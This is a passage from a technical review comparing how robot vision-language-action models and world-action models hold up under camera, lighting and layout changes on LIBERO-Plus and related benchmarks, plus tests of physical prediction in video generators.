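All three lost least to lighting and most to the camera. For w²VLA, the camera loss was about 50 times the lighting loss. (The exact ratio means little, because with one attempt at each of 1,142 lighting tasks, chance alone can shift the score by about two points.)

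The design of w²VLA makes the reason easy to see. It marks the image patches that contain the target object on a heat map, and the policy learns which arm movement goes with which marked patch. A new lamp doesn't change which patch is marked. If the bowl moves, a different patch is marked and the arm has to make a movement it may have practised less, but each patch still corresponds to the same place on the table. Moving the camera changes that correspondence. If a camera one metre from the table turns by 5°, the picture shifts by about 9 cm (100 cm × tan 5°), so the bowl appears in a patch that used to correspond to a spot 9 cm away, and the arm reaches for that spot.

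Tsagkas and colleagues took the heat maps for this test from the simulator's record of the objects' positions, because some LIBERO objects don't look like their names (the "cream cheese", for example, is a plain blue box). The camera failures therefore can't come from failing to find the object in the image. But the exact heat maps also make the lighting result look better than it otherwise would, because changes in lighting can't affect a heat map that comes straight from the simulator. To fix the camera problem, the researchers suggest using depth measurements to express the object's position relative to the robot's base.

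A policy that has memorised its movements fails differently when the layout changes. If a gripper opens to 8 cm and the cube is 5 cm wide, a memorised path still works when the cube is up to 1.5 cm off to either side. Beyond that, the fingers hit the cube or miss it. *StellaVLA* (2026) describes a policy whose input includes a structured example of the task. It scored 23.5 points higher than a similar policy without the example under camera changes, but only 0.1 points higher under layout changes. The paper's explanation is that the example still shows the right procedure after the camera moves, but its spatial relations no longer match once the objects have moved.

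Tests of other models gave mostly similar results. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) ran six robot policies on LIBERO-Plus tasks, and average success was lowest under new camera views (58.3%) and robot changes (60.4%). *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated ABot-M0 on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks, and the model succeeded in 94.9% of the lighting tasks, 79.1% of the layout tasks and 65.7% of the camera tasks.

Camera changes usually reduce performance more than new lighting does, but there is at least one clear exception. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% under camera changes and only 53.5% under new lighting. The paper attributes this to a policy that relies on geometry and motion but overfits to the colours and brightness of its training images.

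The order also depends on how large each change is. *RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in difficulty, and no common unit exists for comparing a 10° camera turn with a red lamp. A benchmark with smaller turns and harsher lighting could reverse the order with the same models.

### From π0 to Qwen-RobotManip

Newer VLAs do much better on the same test:

| Model | Lighting | Layout | Camera | All tasks |
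|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.1% | 28.5% | 0.8% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 85.0% | 68.9% | 13.8% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88.7% | 74.2% | 56.4% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 | 94.9% | 79.1% | 65.7% | 80.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.1% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 84.6% |

The website gmagazine reports 91.4% for Qwen-RobotManip, a 2026 model from Alibaba, but the figure is second-hand and needs some caution. At least one world-action model is in the same range, for which the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives 89.6%.

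The overall score rose by 31 points from π0 to π0.5. About two thirds of that gain came from the camera and starting-pose tasks, where π0 had been very weak. Lighting contributed just over one point because π0 already handled most lighting changes.

The newer models trained on more varied data. Tsagkas and colleagues think the variety of viewpoints and robots in π0.5's data helps explain its robustness. Qwen-RobotManip takes this further, having trained on more than 38,100 hours of openly available data, according to TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026).

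*Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) has the subtitle "Alignment Unlocks Scale", where alignment means making recordings from different robots compatible. gmagazine reports that in one part of the data, 81% of the recordings failed a check that the robot's states matched its actions. The developers also changed how the model describes movement, which it now expresses in the camera's coordinates. If the bowl is to the upper right of the gripper in the picture, "towards the upper right" is correct wherever the camera stands, although the controller needs to know the camera's position to turn that into joint movements. This addresses the same relation that broke in w²VLA. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new coordinates and how much from the extra data.

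Models can score well without large amounts of robot data. The models in *StarVLA-α* (2026), like Wu and colleagues' VLANeXt, beat earlier ones after training only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. *StarVLA-α* attributes its results to a strong vision-language model. Good pretraining on images seems to provide much of the robustness to lighting and background, so models have less to learn from robot data.

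A difference of one or two points between scores from different papers is not good evidence that one model is more robust. Even the published averages for π0.5 differ. Tsagkas and colleagues took their 84.6% from *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026), while gmagazine gives 84.4%. Some of the variation comes from how scores are averaged. According to *DIVA* (2026), the official total weights each factor by its number of tasks. If the seven factor scores behind π0.5's 84.6% counted equally, the average would be 85.6%. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* leaves the instruction tasks out of its robustness average. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample (1,506 tasks), which adds an uncertainty of about two points either way. Developers may also fine-tune the same base model differently.

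### Three other benchmarks

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) makes the same 40 tasks harder by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes an official protocol of 20 attempts at each of the ten tasks in a group, or 200 attempts per score. According to the project's *LIBERO PRO Webpage*, models that succeed more than 90% of the time on ordinary LIBERO fall to 0.0% on LIBERO-PRO. *LIBERO-PRO* concludes that the high scores mostly reflect rote memorisation.

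A fall to zero and the moderate layout losses on LIBERO-Plus can both be true of the same policy, because the measured loss depends heavily on how far the objects move. The gripper in the earlier example works perfectly with a cube 1 cm out of place and never with one 10 cm out of place. The fall to zero shows that a good average on small displacements does not guarantee success on larger ones. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces another benchmark, LIBERO-Gen, and describes the same combination of failures, in which models do not respond to changes in meaning but fail after trivial changes to the scene.

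In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) used their own benchmark instead of LIBERO. It has 28 tasks for one or two arms and 19 kinds of change, including new colours, textures, lighting, extra objects and camera positions. They trained each policy on 100 unaltered demonstrations per task and tested every change 200 times per task. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a much smaller policy without pretraining. Visual changes lowered ACT's score by about 29 points on average, but lowered π0.5's by only 7.7 points with one arm and 9.9 with two. This fits the idea that pretraining on images protects against visual change.

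But π0.5 also started with lower success rates, which left less room for a drop. Without any changes, it succeeded in only 21.2% of one-armed and 12.6% of two-armed attempts, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. Morgan and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging only over tasks with at least 10% success before any changes, but a policy that starts at 20% still can't drop by 29 percentage points. Randomising the objects' starting positions lowered success rates more than most visual changes did, and with two arms π0.5 lost about half of its successes. Unlike OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's Object tasks, π0.5 also depended heavily on the instruction. With two arms, it lost 72% of its successes when the instruction was missing and 91% when it consisted of random words.

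The third benchmark, *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), covers 6,300 task instances and 3,089 objects. It tests six abilities, such as spatial reasoning, with matched tasks inside and outside the training distribution, and separately tests combinations of disturbances. The 12 VLAs averaged 32.9% on the in-distribution tasks and 7.2% on the others. SimpleVLA-RL scored 8.0% overall, despite a reported 99.1% on LIBERO. The models also had to carry out unfamiliar tasks, so these figures measure more than the effect of a changed image. The low in-distribution average shows that a high LIBERO score carries over poorly to another set of tasks.

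Average robustness scores fell from 16.5 with one category of disturbance to 2.9 with three, which supports Fei and colleagues' finding that changes compound. Training π0.5 further on data chosen to target its weaknesses raised its score on a selected combination by 31.8 points in new scenarios. Training on single-factor data from LIBERO-Plus raised it by only 10.9, although that dataset had more successful recordings. Robots that will face several changes at once seem to benefit from training data that combines them, which is harder to provide than data covering each change separately.

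### Recovery from one demonstration

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, argue that when a policy performs much worse under a new camera, the trouble lies mainly in the part of the network that turns the image into features, and that the part that chooses movements is still sound. To test this, they left nearly all of π0.5 unchanged and corrected only its image features.

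Their simplest method adds two learned lists of numbers, γ and β. If F is the list of features for one image patch, the corrected features are

F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β

where ⊙ means that each feature has its own multiplier. The same correction applies to every patch in every image. If the new viewpoint made one feature 20% too small everywhere, for example, a γ of 0.25 would restore it. The method has only about 4,000 adjustable numbers, while π0.5 has more than three billion. With one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint, success rose from 48.5% to 87.1%.

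A second method adjusts the image encoder. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 1,000 × 1,000, B is 1,000 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,000, the method trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. With 4.7 million trainable numbers in total, it reached 90.8%, slightly better than a common fine-tuning method with 467 million.

This is good evidence that much of the loss from camera changes is recoverable. But it is hard to reconcile with the explanation for w²VLA, because a correction that is the same for every patch can't move the bowl from one patch to another. Perhaps π0.5, which trained on many viewpoints, can already handle several relations between picture and table, and the correction selects which one it uses. I don't think the experiment shows whether this is right.

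Once a policy has trained on a demonstration from the new camera, that viewpoint is part of its training data, so the 87.1% doesn't measure performance under an unseen viewpoint. One demonstration per task is little work for a factory that installs a camera once, but it helps less if people keep knocking the camera. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark around viewpoint, lighting, texture and image noise, so it doesn't show whether the same correction would help when objects move.

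### Simulation and real robots

Almost all of these figures come from simulators, which make it easy to run ten thousand tests but simplify light and contact. Morgan and colleagues note that *Colosseum V2* has only rigid objects and doesn't fully model friction and touch. Tests of the same changes on real robots are rarer and much smaller.

Morgan and colleagues repeated five of their one-armed tasks on hardware, with ACT as the policy and 20 attempts per task and condition. Simulated success explained about half of the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). On their fitted line, a policy that succeeds 50% of the time in reality would score about 58% in simulation. Simulation predicted relative losses better. After the researchers divided each result by the success rate under unchanged conditions, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 points on average.

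That is accurate enough to take a 60-point loss seriously, but not to confirm that a modern VLA loses only one or two points under new lighting. The hardware tests changed the size and colour of the object and the colours of the light, table and background, and in one condition removed the instruction. They didn't change the camera position or layout, so the largest simulated losses haven't been checked on hardware. Developers also show real robots working in new scenes, as in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-RobotManip*, but videos of completed tasks don't give a success rate.

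Tsagkas and colleagues tested w²VLA on a real robot with three to five extra objects on the table. Its score on the trained tasks fell by 16.6 points, though the test had only about a dozen attempts. The heat maps still highlighted the right object, but the gripper sometimes closed in mid-air.

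## Whether predicting the future makes robot policies more robust

World-action models (WAMs) have scored from about 50% to about 90% on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark of altered scenes that also exposed the weaknesses of vision-language-action models (VLAs). Because these scores vary so much, a comparison of one WAM with one VLA can favor either type. Experiments that change only one part of a policy are more informative, and several groups ran them in 2026.

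### Adding a prediction task to a VLA

The simplest test is to train the same VLA with and without a prediction task. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, connected a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to a module that produces actions by flow matching. One version learned only actions. Four others also learned to predict features of the coming camera images, as computed by the image encoder DINOv3. Their training loss was

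L = L_action + λ(1 − cos(ẑ, z))

where z is the encoder's features for the future images, ẑ is the policy's prediction of them and λ is the weight on prediction. The second term is zero when the two point in the same direction.

The four versions differ in where the prediction takes place. One uses a small predictor during training and discards it afterwards, so the robot runs the same network as the baseline. Another adds a few tokens that summarise the future. A third runs a second network alongside the first, and the fourth has a separate predictor that passes its finished prediction to the action module.

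| Version | Ordinary LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Lighting | Layout | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 96.7% | 71.8% | 96.0% | 71.3% | 48.2% |
| Predictor in training only | 98.6% | 74.1% | 94.6% | 73.9% | 58.0% |
| Extra future tokens | 97.6% | 72.9% | 95.1% | 69.5% | 54.4% |
| Second network alongside | 97.9% | 76.2% | 97.6% | 75.2% | 59.7% |
| Separate predictor | 98.2% | 74.7% | 96.8% | 75.9% | 55.7% |

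All four predicting versions beat the baseline on LIBERO-Plus, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. If each version attempted every task once, chance could produce a difference of about 1.3 points, so it could explain the smallest gain. The gains were largest under camera changes and image noise. Under lighting changes, the baseline already succeeded 96% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement.

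While acting, the last two versions also received DINOv3's features of the current image, which the baseline didn't have. Part of their gain may therefore come from the second image encoder rather than from prediction. The version that predicts only in training didn't receive these features, so its gain of 2.3 points is probably the fairest estimate of what the prediction task adds to this VLA. For comparison, OpenVLA-OFT gained 11.6 points when Fei and colleagues trained it further on altered scenes.

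Robustness also depends on what the policy predicts. Features from DINOv3 and from SigLIP, another image encoder, helped in all four designs. Features from the Wan video generator's frame compressor, which keep the detail needed to reconstruct the pixels, did worse on altered scenes. V-JEPA 2.1's features gave the second-network design its best result on LIBERO-Plus but made the separate-predictor design do worse than the baseline. Ma, Chen and colleagues also started from π0.5 and found that adding prediction to a VLA with extensive robot training works better when the predictor is separate from the main network.

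### Whether the robot needs a future while it acts

A WAM starts from a video generator, so it has learned to predict before it is trained on any robot data. Zhou and colleagues asked whether it also has to represent the future while the robot is working. They compared an explicit WAM, which generates future frames as it acts, with a latent WAM, which predicts them only in training.

The explicit and latent WAMs used the same 5-billion-parameter video generator (Wan2.2), 1-billion-parameter action module, demonstrations and amount of training. They differed only in the attention mask, which determines what information each part of the network can use. The action module could use the features computed for future frames in the explicit WAM, but only those for the current image in the latent WAM.

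| Test | Explicit | Latent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO | 97.75% | 96.85% | 0.90 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.72% | 53.75% | 13.97 |
| Ordinary LIBERO, ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.50% | 8.45 |
| Held-out tasks, no data on them | 6.25% | 2.10% | 4.15 |
| Held-out tasks, video without actions | 69.90% | 5.90% | 64.00 |

LIBERO normally provides 40 to 50 demonstrations per task. For the held-out tests, the researchers trained on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and tested on the fourth, holding out each group in turn.

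The two designs scored about equally on the ordinary LIBERO benchmark, but the explicit WAM lost less on altered scenes. It lost 2.9 points to lighting changes, 19.2 to layout changes and 61.4 to camera changes, while the latent WAM lost 19.4, 33.2 and 75.9. Access to the future therefore removed most of the lighting loss, less than half of the layout loss and about a fifth of the camera loss.

The video parts of both WAMs were trained on the same action-free video of the held-out tasks, but only the explicit WAM could use what it had learned to choose actions. Its success rate ranged from about 95% on the Spatial and Object groups to 31.8% on Long. Without the video, both designs nearly always failed. Like DreamZero's gains from action-free video, this is evidence that a model can learn a task from video of it.

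Zhou and colleagues also ran both designs on a real two-armed robot with four tasks, using 200 demonstrations and 30 test runs per task. The score was the share of sub-goals the robot completed. Under familiar conditions, the explicit WAM averaged 87.0% and the latent one 87.6%. When they changed the lighting, layout or background, the explicit WAM fell to 68.3% and the latent one to 25.2%. The test is small, but the gap is even larger than in simulation.

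These experiments compare two kinds of WAM, both trained to predict video, so they don't show that WAMs are more robust than VLAs. The 14-point difference on LIBERO-Plus measures what access to future features adds at run time in this particular design. In the same tests, π0.5 scored 84.4%, well above both WAMs, but it had also trained on far more robot data.

### One pass over pure noise

The explicit WAM runs its video network ten times to turn noise into clear frames. Zhou and colleagues tested how many of those passes matter by stopping the video network early, without any retraining, and keeping its features fixed while the action module finished.

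On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, a single pass over pure noise beat the latent WAM by 26.4 points on altered scenes, by 8.2 points with ten demonstrations per task, and by 89.8 points on held-out tasks with video. The other nine passes slightly lowered success on altered scenes and added at most 1.8 points to the other results.

It may seem odd that noise can help a robot. The noise contains no information about the future, but the network's response to it does. Flow matching trains the video network to predict the direction from noise ε to the future frames y. When its input is pure noise, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is

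v = E[y | o, ℓ] − ε

where E[y | o, ℓ] is the average of all the futures that fit the current image o and the instruction ℓ. To predict well on the first pass, the network already has to work out roughly where things will end up. If the arm could go round a mug on either side, the average is a blurred picture with a faint arm on both sides. That would make a poor video, but it still shows where the cube should end up. The action module uses the internal features that the network computes on the way to this answer.

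A further test supports this account. Zhou and colleagues trained versions that used zeros or learned placeholders in place of the noise from which the action module's features are computed. On altered Spatial scenes, success fell from 87.5% to 65.3% with zeros and to 59.8% with placeholders, so extra space in the input is not enough. They attribute the drop to the video network's original training, which taught it to process noisy frames but never included either substitute.

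Controlled tests by Wang and colleagues on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, support the same conclusion. A WAM that first generated the whole video and then recovered the actions from it succeeded 88.0% of the time. One that refined video and actions together succeeded 92.4% of the time, and starting to refine either one earlier brought no improvement. Generating a clear video of the future seems to add little to what the network has already computed by the first pass.

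Zhou and colleagues used their finding to build Simple-WAM, which makes one pass over pure noise and is trained on that case for half of its video training. It takes 74.7 milliseconds per chunk of actions, compared with 286.9 for the explicit WAM and 62.0 for the latent one, and it scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus. Its largest gains over the explicit WAM came under changes in image noise, camera, background and starting pose. The researchers suggest that these changes corrupt the frames an explicit WAM generates, and that Simple-WAM avoids this problem by leaving the future as noise. The extra training on pure noise also helped, raising success on altered Spatial scenes from 83.3% to 87.5%.

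### A latent WAM that stayed robust

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a WAM has to model the future at run time to generalise. *Faster-WAM* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, is hard to reconcile with this. Its model is a latent WAM because it leaves out future frames at run time. It started from the same Wan2.2 generator and added no other robot data, but still scored 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus, close to Simple-WAM. Fast-WAM, the latent design whose settings Zhou and colleagues copied, scored 51.5%.

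| Change | Fast-WAM | Faster-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 78.2% | 94.2% |
| Layout | 60.7% | 81.7% |
| Camera | 16.4% | 76.5% |
| Starting pose | 44.5% | 58.3% |
| Image noise | 37.7% | 84.6% |

Fast-WAM and Faster-WAM differ mainly in the action module. Fast-WAM's has many layers, each of which can use only the matching layer of the video network. Faster-WAM's has a single layer, which uses a learned mixture of features from all 30 layers of the video network. The mixture has only 720 adjustable numbers. Faster-WAM's action module also receives the instruction and the robot's joint angles only through the video network.

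Ma, Xue and colleagues suspect that a large action module overfits a small set of demonstrations. If the instruction and starting joint angles are enough to identify each training task, a module that receives both directly can learn to replay a stored motion and make little use of the picture. A small module that gets everything through the video network has less opportunity to do this. When the researchers made their changes one at a time, the single layer alone improved robustness, and removing the direct inputs improved it substantially further.

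Fast-WAM's score comes from another paper, so this comparison is less strictly matched than the one by Zhou and colleagues. But the gap of 26.8 points is too large to attribute to differences in testing, since Fast-WAM's scores in three papers (49.1%, 51.5% and 53.8%) differ by less than five points.

Future features at run time therefore help one design a great deal, but a WAM can be robust without them. Adding them to Faster-WAM would show whether they still help when the action module has little capacity to memorise. The hardware results don't yet include a test of robustness. On four ordinary tasks with a real arm, Faster-WAM succeeded 81.3% of the time, Fast-WAM 80.0% and π0.5 86.3%.

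### Released WAMs and released VLAs

The comparisons so far leave open whether WAMs are more robust than VLAs. In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested finished models, most of them as released by their developers. On LIBERO-Plus, the VLA π0.5 came first with 85.7%, ahead of the WAMs Cosmos-Policy (82.2%) and GE-Act (80.3%). When the researchers applied LIBERO-Plus's seven kinds of change to RoboTwin 2.0, the WAM LingBot-VA came first with 74.2%, while π0.5 scored 58.6%.

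The second result is weaker evidence for WAMs than it appears, because LingBot-VA already had most of its lead over π0.5 on the ordinary RoboTwin tasks. It succeeded in 92.1% of them, compared with 78.4% for π0.5, and the published totals include these tasks as an eighth condition. Averaged over the seven changes alone, LingBot-VA's success rate fell by 20.5 points and π0.5's by 22.6.

The losses from each kind of change, in percentage points, differ much more than these averages:

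| Change | LingBot-VA (RoboTwin) | π0.5 (RoboTwin) | Cosmos-Policy (LIBERO-Plus) | π0.5 (LIBERO-Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 3.1 | 28.8 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Layout | 4.2 | 21.6 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Camera | 63.2 | 32.8 | 22.7 | 21.5 |

On RoboTwin, the WAM was much less sensitive to new lighting and extra objects, but much more sensitive to a moved camera. On LIBERO-Plus, it had no advantage under any of the three changes. LingBot-VA's performance may drop so little under RoboTwin's layout changes because they only add irrelevant objects, whereas LIBERO-Plus also moves the target.

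π0.5 lost nothing to lighting on one benchmark and 28.8 points on the other, so its robustness can't be a fixed property of the design. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for RoboTwin themselves, and a less successful fine-tuning run could explain both its low starting score and its sensitivity to light. Their rerun of an older VLA shows how much such details matter. With a different software implementation, π0 scored 69.4% on LIBERO-Plus instead of the published 53.6%, and its camera score was 61.0% instead of 13.8%. Some of the apparent progress from π0 to π0.5 may therefore reflect the implementation.

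Zhang and colleagues make a more convincing case that WAMs need less robot data. Cosmos-Policy started as a general video generator and was fine-tuned directly on the benchmark's demonstrations. π0.5 was first trained on web data and recordings from many robots, including 400 hours from mobile ones. The two were almost equally robust even though Cosmos-Policy had much less robot training, which suggests that video pretraining can replace some robot training.

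WAMs are often slower than π0.5. In the same study, π0.5 took 63 milliseconds per chunk of actions, GE-Act took 300 and Cosmos-Policy 390, while LingBot-VA took more than five seconds in its RoboTwin setting. But WAMs don't have to be slower, since Ma, Xue and colleagues measured 52 milliseconds for Faster-WAM and 68 for π0.5 on the same graphics card.

Zhang and colleagues left out DreamZero, a WAM by Ye and colleagues, because retraining it for the benchmarks would have taken too many resources and its software takes over 15 minutes to warm up.

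Success rates also don't measure differences in how the robots behave. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares the movements of WAMs and VLAs in simulation and analyses their internal features. The WAMs often moved the target object further towards the goal and disturbed other objects less, and more of their internal features related to the future. We would expect these differences if prediction helps, but the paper calls its evidence associative because the public models it compares differ in many ways besides prediction.

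### OpenWAM's opposite conclusion

Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from tests of their own model, OpenWAM-α. They argue that WAMs fit familiar conditions better than VLAs do but generalise less well to new ones. OpenWAM-α did well on most of the eight simulated benchmarks but scored only 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus. The next table combines their figures with those for GE-Act, Faster-WAM and Simple-WAM from the studies above.

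| Model | Kind | Other robot training | Lighting | Layout | Camera | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | WAM | No | 78.2% | 60.7% | 16.4% | 51.5% |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | Yes | 97.0% | 77.5% | 33.8% | 69.2% |
| Faster-WAM | WAM | No | 94.2% | 81.7% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| Simple-WAM | WAM | No | 95.8% | 83.4% | 55.6% | 79.5% |
| GE-Act | WAM | Yes | 95.8% | 80.2% | 60.7% | 80.3% |
| Being-H0.7 | WAM | Yes | 97.8% | 88.5% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
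| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | No | 96.5% | 82.2% | 75.8% | 82.2% |
| ImageWAM | WAM | No | 98.1% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| ABot-M0.5 | WAM | Yes | 94.0% | 85.2% | 70.5% | 83.4% |
| StarVLA | VLA | No | 95.7% | 76.9% | 52.5% | 74.1% |
| π0.5 | VLA | Yes | 96.2% | 84.5% | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | Yes | 96.6% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 89.0% |

(The figure for Qwen-RobotManip is a little lower than the 91.4% that gmagazine reports.)

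Wang and colleagues give two explanations for their model's weakness. The first is its training data. LIBERO-Plus uses a single-armed robot, but OpenWAM-α was trained on relatively few single-armed robots, and the real recordings among them came from one platform with fixed camera positions. ABot-M0.5 and Being-H0.7 were trained on far larger and more varied single-arm collections. On this explanation, which is close to the coverage view, a model generalises to a benchmark when its pretraining included similar robots and surroundings.

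A controlled test on RoboTwin supports part of this. It compared no robot pretraining with 600 hours of it, keeping the design and fine-tuning fixed. Pretraining helped a little in familiar scenes and much more in randomised ones. Replacing some of the robot recordings with video filmed from people's viewpoint further improved the results in randomised scenes. But data can't be the whole explanation, because in the table above Cosmos-Policy and ImageWAM both beat OpenWAM-α by at least 13 points with no additional robot training.

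The other explanation is that predicting pixel detail makes policies less robust to some visual changes. OpenWAM-α, Fast-WAM and ABot-M0.5 all predict several future frames in a compressed form that retains pixel detail, and all three do worst or nearly worst when the camera moves or the image becomes noisy. OpenWAM-α scored 33.8% and 39.8% on these changes but 97.0% under new lighting. Wang and colleagues call this an inherent limit of pixel prediction that only large-scale pretraining can compensate for. They point out that ImageWAM, which predicts one future frame instead of a sequence, and Being-H0.7, which uses V-JEPA 2.1 features, both cope much better.

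The VLA experiments by Ma, Chen and colleagues give some support to the idea that pixel prediction may make a policy more fragile, because the video generator's compressed frames were a worse prediction target than DINOv3's features. But the limit can't be inherent, because Faster-WAM learned to predict compressed frames with the same Wan2.2 generator and no additional robot data, and it scored 76.5% under camera changes and 84.6% with noise. A different action module can apparently recover most of the lost robustness.

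### What the studies held fixed

| Comparison | Pretrained network | Robot data | Training budget | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma, Chen and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Whether and how a VLA predicts the future |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same | Same | Same | Whether the action module can use future features |
| Ma, Xue and colleagues, against Fast-WAM | Same | Same | Separate runs | Size, connections and inputs of the action module |
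| Wang and colleagues, pretraining tests | Same | Varied | Same | Presence and source of robot pretraining |
| Wang and colleagues, WAMs against VLAs | Different | Different | Different | The whole model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different | Different | Different | The whole model |
| *Beyond Task Success* | Different | Different | Different | The whole model |

The seemingly contradictory findings of Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues come from different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared WAMs that can use future features at run time with WAMs that can't. Wang and colleagues compared whole WAMs with whole VLAs. In their cleanest comparison, StarVLA beat Fast-WAM by 22.6 points on LIBERO-Plus, and neither had any other robot training. But Fast-WAM is the latent design that proved fragile in both WAM experiments. ImageWAM, which also had no other robot training, beat StarVLA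 by 9 points.

The same choice undermines Wang and colleagues' explanation for the supposed weakness of WAMs, which is that errors build up over a long predicted future when conditions are unfamiliar. Fast-WAM generates no future frames while it acts, so it can't accumulate these errors, and the version that does generate them was 14 points more robust.

Their claim about familiar conditions has better support, at least on RoboTwin, where Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA exceed 90% and π0.5 reaches about 80%. On ordinary LIBERO, recent models of both kinds score between 96% and 99%, so neither kind can be far ahead.

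Much of the disagreement between Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also comes from their choice of models. The WAMs that Zhang and colleagues tested were among the more robust ones, and even these scored lower than π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus. Neither study can separate the effect of prediction from the effects of data and training.

None of these comparisons trains a video generator and a vision-language model on the same robot demonstrations, with the same action module and training budget, and then tests both on altered scenes. Such an experiment would show which model is the better starting point for a developer with a fixed amount of robot data, though it couldn't control for the models' different pretraining data.

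## Whether learned dynamics hold in unseen combinations

A robot's success rate depends on its cameras, action module and planner as well as its learned dynamics. The clearest tests of the learned dynamics alone compare a world model's predictions with simulator outcomes, because researchers using a simulator know exactly which situations the model trained on.

### Balls, bars and jars

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simulated two-dimensional scenes. A generator received the first frames of a clip and produced the rest. In the simplest clips, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided or a ball flew in an arc. Because the simulator obeys exact laws, the researchers could compare a ball's speed in the generated video with the correct speed.

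For constant motion at speeds within the trained range, the average error in speed fell from 0.022 with a small model and 30,000 clips to 0.012 with a larger model and three million clips. Measuring speeds in the simulator's own videos gives an error of 0.010, so almost no further improvement was possible. Outside the trained range, more data and larger models didn't help.

Results were more encouraging for new combinations of objects. These tests used PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall, roll and knock into each other. Each type of scene, or template, contains a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which makes 70 templates. Ten of these were kept out of training. People judged 67% of the largest model's clips of new templates abnormal when it had trained on 6 templates, 18% when it had trained on 30 and 10% when it had trained on 60. For familiar templates, the rate was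 always 2% or 3%. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 templates produced abnormal clips 24% of the time.

The project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* concludes that developers should add combinations rather than just more videos. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects, because the 60-template set evidently also had about ten times as many clips as the six-template set. But the model trained on six templates already predicted those six well, so more clips of them would probably have improved its predictions on new templates very little.

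When the models failed, they often copied a similar training case. In one test, the training balls moved at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 in either direction, and the test balls moved at 1.0 to 2.5. Some slow balls that were moving right suddenly reversed direction. The nearest training case by velocity alone is a ball moving right at 2.5, so the match must depend on how the frames look. In another test, the training clips showed red balls and blue squares. The model was given the first frames of a blue ball and turned it into a blue square. In a series of such tests, Kang and colleagues found that the models matched cases by colour first, then by size, velocity and shape.

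A model can handle new PHYRE templates but not a blue ball, and the training data explains much of the difference. In the colour test, colour and shape never varied independently, so "blue things are squares" fitted every training clip. In PHYRE, each kind of object occurs in 35 of the 70 templates, and therefore in at least 25 of the 60 used for training, each time with a different combination of other objects. The models also predicted collisions well at combinations of speeds missing from training when the training data surrounded them, but made large errors when the new speeds lay outside the trained region.

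### Newer generators and real videos

These were small models trained on simple shapes, and commercial generators have since learned from far more video. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on Physics-IQ, a set of 396 real videos of 66 scenarios, such as a rubber duck interrupting a row of falling dominoes. The generators received either a single frame or up to three seconds of video and had to produce the next five seconds.

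The score depends mainly on where and when things move. If the real and generated motion each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the overlap is 50 of the 150 pixels covered by either, or 33%. Because two recordings of falling dominoes are never identical, the researchers filmed every scenario twice and set 100% at the agreement between the two recordings. The best model scored 29.5%. The realism of a model's videos was unrelated to its score, so a realistic clip is little evidence that its physics is right.

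Physics-IQ confirms that video generators can be badly wrong about ordinary motion, but it can't show whether they fail on unseen combinations in particular, because the training data of commercial models is mostly unknown.

A successor, *Apple-π* (2026), separates scenes governed by one law from scenes that combine several, such as a ball that rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. The best video model, Seedance 2.0, averaged 0.473 out of 1. This average includes tasks such as copying printed numbers and choosing the right formula, which a robot doesn't need for predicting motion. Wan2.2 scored 0.645 for copying numbers but only 0.149 for generating the motion.

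The benchmark's developers report that models transfer poorly to scenes that combine several physical laws, but the scores are mixed. Wan2.2 scored lower on these scenes (0.200) than on any of the three single-law groups. The related model VBVR-Wan2.2 scored 0.387 on them, higher than its scores for gravity (0.347) and collisions (0.375).

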